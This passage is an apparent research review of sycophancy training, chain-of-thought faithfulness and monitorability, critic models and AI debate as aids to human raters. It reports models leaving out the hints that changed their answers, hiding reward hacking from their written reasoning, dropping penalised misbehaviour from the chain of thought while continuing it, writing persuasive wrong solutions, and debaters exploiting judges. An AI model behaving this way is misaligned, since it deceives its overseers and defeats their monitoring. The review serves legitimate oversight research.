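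| | Resisting only | 93.4% | 14.4% |
| | Balanced | 26.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety (Tan and colleagues) | None | 5.8% | 71.7% |
| | Resisting only | 99.3% | 1.2% |
| | Balanced | 86.0% | 70.3% |

Training only to resist produced stubborn models every time. Balanced training avoided this, and on trivia it improved both rates. The 70-billion-parameter model also stopped losing accuracy when asked "Are you sure?", a question that had cut its accuracy from 73% to 40% before training. But on professional knowledge, the balanced model still abandoned almost three-quarters of its right answers after three rounds. Its success on the safety questions may be partly because training also taught it which answers were safe. Its accuracy on them before any persuasion rose from 72% to 89%, and a model that recognises the safe option can defend it without weighing the argument.

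Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found direct evidence of such a shortcut. They could predict with 96% accuracy when a balanced 8-billion-parameter model would change its answer, using only the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to choose whichever answer it already found more plausible. This helps it keep a correct answer of 96 when a user says 100, as long as it finds 96 more likely. But it offers little help when a user's correct objection leads to an answer the model finds improbable, and those are the objections the model could learn the most from.

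In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of the objection. Their scripted user either named a wrong answer without giving a reason or supplied a note with real evidence for the right one. They trained four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets. On the fact-checking dataset, training Llama 3.1 8B only to resist pressure reduced the share of right answers it abandoned by 33 percentage points, but also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected when shown evidence by about 50 points. Training it both to resist pressure and to respond to evidence reduced the share of abandoned right answers by 26 points without reducing the share of corrected wrong ones.

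Results like that were not typical. Joint training failed to improve both skills in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-8B, which had abandoned only 17% of its right answers before training, became more likely to abandon them on three of the four datasets. The evidence in these tests always supported the right answer, so a model could pass by accepting anything that looked like a reference note.

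Reinforcement learning may be better than imitation at teaching models to accept correct challenges while still resisting false ones. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models with simulated users who tentatively suggested the correct answer after a model had made a mistake. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting sycophancy accepted 27–47% of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's method, which rewards the reasoning that leads to the answer, accepted 65–80% and still resisted false suggestions well.

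So training can make models give in less often without making them stubborn, but so far only in small or medium-sized open models, on questions with known answers, and against objections that a script or another model supplied. The trainer needs the known answers to determine which objections the model should have accepted. Lee's experiments show how much this knowledge matters. He altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to make it keep its answers. Doing this whenever a classifier judged an answer to be right raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, even though the classifier could rank a right answer above a wrong one 81% of the time. Doing it only when the answer really was right raised accuracy by 6.9 points.

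## Does correcting the written reasoning correct how the model reaches its answer?

When a rater rejects the step "a fall of 20% brings it back to 100", training makes the model less likely to write that sentence. The rater hopes the model will also stop making the mistake, but that depends on whether the sentence helped produce the answer, and nobody can tell that just by reading it.

Suppose a model correctly answers "lower" to the price question. Someone then adds to the prompt that a professor thinks the price is unchanged, and the model switches to "unchanged" and explains that the percentages cancel. If the explanation doesn't mention the professor, it leaves out what changed the answer. A rater who corrects the arithmetic may be correcting a reason the model supplied after choosing its answer, and another professor's opinion could sway the model just as easily.

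Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Reasoning can be faithful but wrong, if the model really did treat the percentages as cancelling out. It can also be sound but unfaithful, if the model took the right answer from a hint and then wrote a correct derivation.

### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

The usual test of faithfulness works like the professor example. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint, keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and count how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint with multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it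 only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

In the Anthropic study, reinforcement learning on final answers made the reasoning modestly more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, this appeared in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

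Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with openly available weights, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs that included one. In those cases, the rate at which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When a hint that appealed to sycophancy changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 53.9% of the time, one of the lowest rates for any type of hint.

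Language models and keyword patterns were used to classify the cases, and three classification methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the range across the 12 models is too wide for the choice of classifier to explain.

Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out a lot. Whatever the cause, a user who sees only the final answer is objecting to the less complete account.

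### Answers that survive an error in the reasoning

A hint test covers one influence that the researchers added, so it can't show whether the other steps in the reasoning affected the answer. To test that, researchers change a step and see whether the answer changes.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, tested four open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They had GPT-5 write an arithmetic mistake for each question, such as 3 + 4 = 6, placed it at the start of the model's reasoning, and let the model continue. In one case, the model carried the mistake through its reasoning and concluded $20, but then gave the correct answer, $18.

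The three DeepSeek-R1 models in the study recovered silently like this on 55–78% of GSM8K problems and 41–59% of the harder MATH500 problems. They corrected the mistake in their written reasoning in fewer than 6% of the GSM8K cases. Qwen3-4B did so much more often, on 42.7% of GSM8K problems and 81.9% of MATH500 problems. It recovered silently on another 20.1% of GSM8K problems and 10.8% of MATH500 problems.

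Phan and colleagues considered whether the models had memorised the answers or solved the problems again. Silent recovery continued on newly written problems, and when the researchers hid the question and gave the model only the faulty reasoning. Hiding the question doesn't entirely rule out a fresh calculation, since a line such as 3 + 4 = 6 contains the numbers needed to correct it.

To find the mechanism inside the models, the researchers then averaged the models' internal activity over runs with silent recovery and over ordinary correct runs. They call the difference between the two averages the critique vector. Adding this vector to Qwen3-4B's activity raised its accuracy on GSM8K problems with inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. The vector therefore has a causal effect on recovery. In the R1 model with 32 billion weights, the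 word most strongly associated with the vector was "Wait".

Models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. Without inserted errors, wrong reasoning preceded a right answer on at most 1.9% of problems, partly because the reasoning was seldom wrong. When it was wrong, the models recovered 0% to 11% of the time, still far below the rate for inserted errors. The difficulty of the problems may explain much of this gap. GPT-5 inserted errors on problems the models could usually solve, whereas a model's own errors tend to occur on problems it lacks the knowledge to solve.

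This is moderately good news for people who mark steps, because the mistakes they see in practice usually appear in the answer too. But it doesn't prove that the written mistake caused the wrong answer. The reasoning and the answer would also agree if the model had already settled on "unchanged" and then written a justification.

### What rewarding better steps could change

Suppose raters object to "lower, because the cut came last", and training makes the model stop writing it. The model may now work out the answer differently, or it may only explain it differently. One way to find out is to ask about a 20% cut followed by a 20% rise, where the correct answer is also "lower". A model that still relies on the last change will answer "higher", even if its explanation sounds better.

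This question tests the computation but not the faithfulness of the text, so a developer needs a hint test as well.

| What training improved | New problems on which the old reasoning fails | Hints that change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the computation | More right answers | Acknowledged as often as before |
| Only the explanation's appearance | No more right answers | Acknowledged as often as before |
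| The computation and the text's faithfulness | More right answers | Acknowledged more often |

In the DeepMind study of grade-school problems, models trained to imitate people's worked solutions made far fewer wrong steps on the way to correct answers than models trained on final answers, but gave only slightly fewer wrong answers. Without a hint test, we can't tell whether the text also became a better record of how the model reached its answers.

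Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, measured both. They rewarded a 4-billion-weight Gemma model for reasoning that its answer seemed to depend on. No people gave feedback. For each correct response, the trainer shuffled the reasoning steps several times and calculated

score = log-probability of the answer after the original steps − average log-probability after the shuffled steps,

with each log-probability averaged over the answer's tokens. If the first term is −0.1 and the second is −0.9, the score is 0.8. A high score suggests that the answer follows from the steps in their original order. Shuffling leaves the content of each step alone, so the answer can't become less likely just because information has disappeared.

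The trainer ranked the correct responses to each question by this score and gave those near the top a bonus and those near the bottom a penalty. On 500 logic and game problems of kinds the model had not trained on, accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 41.8% after training on final answers alone. When a hint had changed its answer, the model acknowledged the hint 34.0% of the time, compared with 20.2% for the best of the other methods.

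Both the model's computation and the faithfulness of its written reasoning therefore seem to have improved, though the model still didn't mention two-thirds of the hints that influenced its answers. Language models judged whether it had mentioned them. The shuffling score is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the trainer calculated it with a frozen copy of the model from before training. The current model could learn to write steps that affect the frozen copy's answers but not its own.

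Other rewards with the same aim did worse. One rewards the model for changing its answer when its reasoning is cut short, and it lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar problems from the untrained model's 37.0% to 34.2%. Another rewards the model for following mistakes inserted into its reasoning, which discourages the kind of recovery that Phan and colleagues observed. Yu and colleagues found that such rewards could make reasoning less informative and reduce self-correction.

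These results suggest that rewarding reasoning can improve both the model's computation and its written reasoning, but that the written reasoning can also improve without much change in the computation. The evidence that both can improve together comes mainly from one small model and a reward designed for that purpose. A rater's approval rewards steps that look right and isn't designed to improve both. None of these experiments trained a model on people's objections and then tested its faithfulness.

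### Training for reasoning that people can check

A developer might accept unfaithful reasoning if people could reliably use it to check the answer. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, OpenAI researchers Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to write solutions that people can check. They call reasoning legible if it is clear and easy to check, and they point out that a reader can use a legible solution to verify the answer without knowing how the model reached it.

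A model from the GPT-4 family was first trained only to get grade-school mathematics problems right. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways and eventually wrote largely unintelligible text. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which in the main experiments used about a thousandth of the prover's computation. The verifier learned from known answers to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions that included the latest deceptive ones.

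The reward prioritized persuasiveness over correctness. The trainer subtracted the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. In the helpful role, a correct solution 0.8 above average earned 0.8, and an incorrect one at the same level earned −0.8. Any solution at or below average earned −1, even if it was correct, so a correct but unconvincing solution could earn less than a convincing wrong one. A reward that put correctness first was closer to the researchers' theory but led to worse training.

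Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, contractors judged its solutions about as well as the original model's, though the prover was much better at mathematics. It remained less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The set-up may explain part of this loss, because the helpful and sneaky roles shared the same weights and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round.

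People took no part in the training, so the result shows that text written for a small model to check can also become easier for people to check. The result depended on the verifier's size: a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to strong mathematics but poor legibility. Training for checkable reasoning also produced a model that could write persuasive wrong answers on request. These sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

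Some later methods reward reasoning that another model can use, rather than reasoning that it approves. Yu and colleagues describe ReMUL, a 2026 method from Sivakumaran and colleagues that rewards a chain of thought if several other models can derive consistent answers from it. Yu and colleagues also tested a similar reward that checks whether another model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together. Compared with training on final answers, this reward raised accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of problems from 41.8% to 43.8% but lowered it on familiar kinds from 34.5% to 31.0%. Whether such a reward reduces accuracy may therefore depend on which problems developers test.

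### Should developers reward the chain of thought?

Developers can learn things from human objections to a model's reasoning that they can't learn from its final answer, such as that the model relied on the order of the price changes. But if they use those objections to reward the chain of thought, they also reward the model for writing whatever raters accept. Researchers have found that when training penalises misbehaviour in the chain of thought, the model can stop mentioning the misbehaviour but continue it.

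Developers want to avoid this because they use the same text to look for problems. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The text can be useful for this without being completely faithful, as long as it reveals the behaviour the monitor is looking for.

OpenAI therefore tries to keep automated graders from scoring the chain of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning. It says it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning so that the reasoning stays useful to monitors, according to an announcement reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning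 run. The company describes being able to monitor its models as a core part of its own safety case.

OpenAI found that graders had accidentally read the chain of thought during the training of some of its released models. It fixed the faulty reward pathways and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an outside group, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The accidental grading was limited, so we can infer little from it about the effects of sustained grading.

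This pressure could alter a model's chain of thought even if the model can't do so on request, because a reward changes the weights. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which researchers gave models instructions about their chains of thought, such as to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time with long chains, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers had made models much worse at the task. These tests measure how well a model follows an instruction in the prompt, so failing them doesn't show that a model would resist the effect of a reward.

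Newer evidence is less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over their written reasoning, and that better base models and some architecture changes make models better at reasoning without written steps. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Inc. Russia reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading a monitor. If models write down less of their reasoning, people will have fewer steps to object to.

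Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward doesn't guarantee a good record of the model's reasoning either. The model that Kirchner and colleagues trained only for correctness came to write text that people struggled to follow, though it was never rewarded for deceiving them. Right answers also earn full reward when the reasoning behind them is unsound, so there is still a case for process supervision, especially for proofs.

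The conflict is smaller if the model writes two texts. Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating the chain of thought from the proof that the answer is correct. Developers could then train on raters' objections to the explanation that accompanies the answer and leave the chain of thought ungraded. Training on the explanation can still change the chain of thought, because the same weights produce both. But if the model learns to give raters a sound explanation for 96 while its chain of thought still shows that it took the number from a professor, a developer who reads both can see the difference. If the reward had covered the chain of thought too, the model might have learned to leave the professor out of both texts.

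## What helps people find errors they would otherwise miss?

Developers who can't rely on raters' unaided judgement can show them a model's critique, have two models debate in front of them, or improve their working conditions. In trials with people, critiques and debates have both helped, though not on every task. Working conditions have been tested much less. These trials didn't train a model on the raters' judgements, so the idea that better-informed raters produce a better policy is still an assumption.

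### Critics that point out flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained an OpenAI model on human critiques of short summaries. They then asked people to list every flaw they could find in new summaries, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that a person had deliberately hidden. People found these flaws 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques.

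The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest. A second person might have helped as much as the model did. If two people each have an independent 27% chance of finding a flaw, at least one of them finds it 47% of the time. The real figure would be lower because people tend to miss the same difficult flaws.

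A critic helps people find an error only if it can describe the error. A model might give the answer "unchanged" a low chance of being right but write only that the explanation could be clearer. To measure this gap between recognising a flaw and describing it, Saunders and colleagues had the model write two answers to each question and chose between them by two methods. The first used the model's estimate of whether each answer had a flaw. The second used the model's written critiques, and a person (or, on the synthetic tasks, a program) decided whether each critique was valid.

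On summaries, using the model's own estimates to pick answers worked better than using its critiques, and there was no sign that the gap shrank in larger models. The estimates also worked better on one kind of logic puzzle, but the critiques worked better on addition and reading comprehension. The researchers warn that the estimates may partly reflect clues such as writing style, in which case the model had no specific flaw to report.

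*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review ChatGPT's programs. People find it hard to rate a critique if they don't know what is wrong with the program, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into working answers and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries.

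The same contractors then ranked several model critiques of the altered program, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. These rankings were used to train a reward model, whose scores were then used to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning. Critic models trained without inserted bugs did much worse, though GPT-4, not people, judged that comparison.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes reviewing each program. For natural errors, which earlier raters had already noticed, other contractors compared critiques people wrote unaided with two alternatives. They preferred critiques people wrote with CriticGPT's help 60% of the time and CriticGPT's own critiques 63% of the time, so adding a person did not make the critiques more popular.

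Contractors working with CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone, mostly because they deleted some of its comments, but they still invented more than people working unaided. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT, though the researchers describe its rate as "still quite high". Critics that listed more problems caught more real bugs but also invented more, and nobody knows which balance is best for training.

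CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers this severely. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Some reviewers may also have believed a false objection.

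In the one test with an objective answer, an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors. They had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, and couldn't run the code. The researchers think the critic didn't help more because they had sampled many attempts to find these solutions but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique.

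Neither team trained a policy on the assisted judgements. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would compare policies trained with and without assistance, but this was too expensive. They add that a critic could introduce consistent new biases into the labels and make the policy worse.

### Why a critic needs judgement as well as good advice

A developer could reward a critic based only on whether the answer is right after its critique. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can go wrong. In its experiments, an actor model answers a question, a critic comments, and the actor answers again. An automatic check marks both answers, with no people involved.

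Suppose 70% of an actor's first answers are right, and any objection makes it switch between right and wrong half the time. A critic that approves everything leaves 70% of the answers right, and one that objects to everything leaves 50% right. If the critic's reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise, a critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones does best by approving everything, so it never corrects a mistake.

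Xi and colleagues also tried a reward that favours corrections. It pays 1 when a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 when a right answer stays right, and 0 when the final answer is wrong. Approving everything then earns 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 on average, while objecting to everything earns

0.3 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.22.

This critic learns to object even though its objections reduce accuracy from 70% to 50%. A critic that objected only to wrong answers would score higher under either reward and raise accuracy to 85%, but it would first have to learn which answers are wrong. In the experiments, critics rewarded only for usefulness similarly objected too rarely or too often. They got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

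Critique-RL trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward of 1 for correctly judging whether the actor's answer is right, and 0 otherwise. In the second, it keeps that reward and earns another when the actor's revised answer is right. A penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic helps preserve what it learned. Critique-RL reports gains of 9.0% on familiar tasks and 5.7% on unfamiliar ones with Qwen2.5-7B. The actor's weights stayed fixed throughout, so these gains came from better critiques.

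If a critic's reward depends on whether a human rater agrees with it, the critic may also learn to make persuasive false objections, since these are rewarded as much as true ones. Critique-RL doesn't test this because it uses an answer checker, which can't be persuaded.

### Two models arguing before a judge

When a rater doesn't know enough to challenge a model's claims, a second model can challenge them. In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a less capable or less informed judge picks one. Debate is meant to make false claims harder to defend, because an equally capable opponent has a reason to expose them.

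Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether debates between language models help people answer questions about science-fiction stories they cannot read. The debaters could read the stories, and a tool marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate. With a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, they were right 78% of the time.

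The researchers also made the arguments more persuasive by sampling several and keeping the ones a model rated most convincing. When the judges were models, this raised their accuracy in debates but lowered it when there was a single adviser. Training would also make a policy more persuasive, so the result gives some reason to prefer debate as a source of rewards. However, the researchers only selected arguments and did not change any weights.

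The verified quotations were probably essential because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could otherwise invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct. The reward models in Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment had no such protection.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate helped less when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge to quote. Models played every role, including the judge, on nine tasks in subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. Debate beat a single adviser on every task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a hidden text, but had little or no advantage over this on the other tasks.

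They note that the single adviser is an easy baseline to beat, because it argues for the wrong answer half the time. In another test, they let the adviser choose its own side. The judge believed it as often when it chose wrongly as when it chose rightly, so training on those verdicts would have reinforced the adviser's mistakes. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often, but it also accepted slightly fewer right ones.

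Two newer trials used human judges who could form their own opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

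| Trial | Human judges' accuracy with one adviser | Human judges' accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% unaided, 78% with help | 60% unaided, 88% with help |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% before, 60.0% after | 63.2% before, 70.1% after |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% before, 48.8% after | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |

Debate did better than the single adviser each time, but the gains were much smaller in the newer trials. Only about half of the 16-point gain in the 2026 trial is clearly due to the arguments, because a group that starts at 41% with two options to choose from would rise to about 50% if everyone guessed again. When the researchers asked a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase was far from statistically significant.

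Carro and colleagues also tested models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Developers who replace human judges with weaker models to save money may therefore lose the benefit seen in the human trials.

All the evidence on training policies through debate comes from experiments with such model judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a model judge decides. The paper reports less reward hacking than with ordinary training on AI feedback (RLAIF). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate gives a weaker judge better reward labels. Carro and colleagues describe another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training improved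 mathematical accuracy but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

### Better conditions for rating

Access to the evidence has the clearest measured effect. In Khan and colleagues' trial, model judges were right 92.5% of the time when they could read the story and 76% when they could only follow a debate about it. People who had read such stories in an earlier study were right 89% of the time, about the same as human judges who had only followed a debate. Kenton and colleagues found that debate was no more accurate than giving the judge the text. If a rater has time to read the source, a developer should supply it before trying anything more elaborate.

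Time and expertise probably matter too, but the evidence is indirect. McAleese and colleagues read their contractors' reviews and attributed the missed bugs mainly to short reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The reviews were short even though contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each, so more time alone might not have solved the problem. These causes are the researchers' interpretation of the reviews, and they did not vary time or expertise in an experiment.

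Questions with known answers make ratings more consistent. Contractors agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of the bug, and they agreed most about whether a critique had mentioned that bug. A developer can also mix such questions into ordinary work to find careless raters, as OpenAI did when it built PRM800K. But raters can agree and still be wrong, and those who do well on planted errors may still miss other kinds.

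Paying evaluators for accuracy should discourage quick approvals, but this is based on reasoning rather than experimental evidence. Wen and colleagues offered all their evaluators more money for correct judgements. The evaluators still made many mistakes, and without a group that wasn't offered the bonus, we can't tell whether it helped. A developer can also pay such a bonus only where the right answer is known.

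People are poor judges of their own critiques, so it helps to have someone else judge them. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, so they stopped contractors from rating their own work in the evaluations. For whole answers, several judges may be better than one. In the trial by Carro and colleagues, a weighted vote among human judges who had seen a debate was right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Voting helps only to the extent that judges make different mistakes.

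### Shared blind spots and deference

Both kinds of help depend on models, and a critic may miss the policy's errors, especially if the two share a base model. If both treat the two percentages as shares of the same price, the critic will approve the answer "unchanged". A rater who might otherwise have checked the arithmetic may then decide there is no need.

This could turn a helpful critic into a harmful one during training. Suppose an unaided rater catches 30% of the policy's errors. The critic flags half of them, and the rater accepts 90% of the flags. When the critic finds nothing, the rater relaxes and catches only 15%. With the critic's help, the rater catches

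0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 52.5%.

Training on these judgements reduces the errors that the critic can detect. If the critic flags only 10% of the remaining errors, the same calculation gives 22.5%, which is worse than having no critic.

Some evidence supports both parts of this objection. CriticGPT learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, so its training created a new blind spot. Its failure on competition problems is also a concern, because ChatGPT itself wrote the faulty solutions. But neither result shows that a critic and a policy trained together would share more blind spots over repeated rounds.

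People's tendency to defer to an adviser is better documented. In the trial by Rahman and colleagues, judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when the adviser argued for a wrong one. They did distinguish somewhat between good and bad advice, since they switched 75% of the time when they were wrong and the adviser was right. But the adviser had instructions to argue for its side, so an ordinary critic might mislead people less often.

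*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have pulled the ratings together, an effect the 2026 paper calls anchoring. With so few people and no correct rating to compare against, we can't tell whether the ratings were also less accurate.

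*READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The AI may still have helped the people, as CriticGPT helped contractors, so a developer should compare the team with both the unaided rater and the critic alone.

A common precaution is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, requires this and then shows the two assessments side by side. This is a sensible way to record people's independent views, but it doesn't prevent deference. Rahman and colleagues' judges also recorded an answer first, and half of those who faced a wrong adviser still abandoned a correct answer.

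Adding an opponent helped more. Among judges with mainstream views, about 36% of those who started out right switched to a wrong answer after hearing one adviser, compared with 13% after a debate. Sceptical judges showed no clear difference. Even in a debate, both sides could overlook the same flaw, because the debaters in these human trials were copies of the same model.

Developers could use a different model as the critic or ask several different judges. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that varied juries would be harder to exploit, but in their own tests, adding more model judges to a panel did not significantly improve its accuracy.

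A developer can also check for both problems directly. After each round of training, experts collect real errors from the current policy, and raters look for them with and without the critic. The developer should separately count the errors that the critic doesn't mention. If raters find fewer of those with the critic than without it, the critic is making them less careful.
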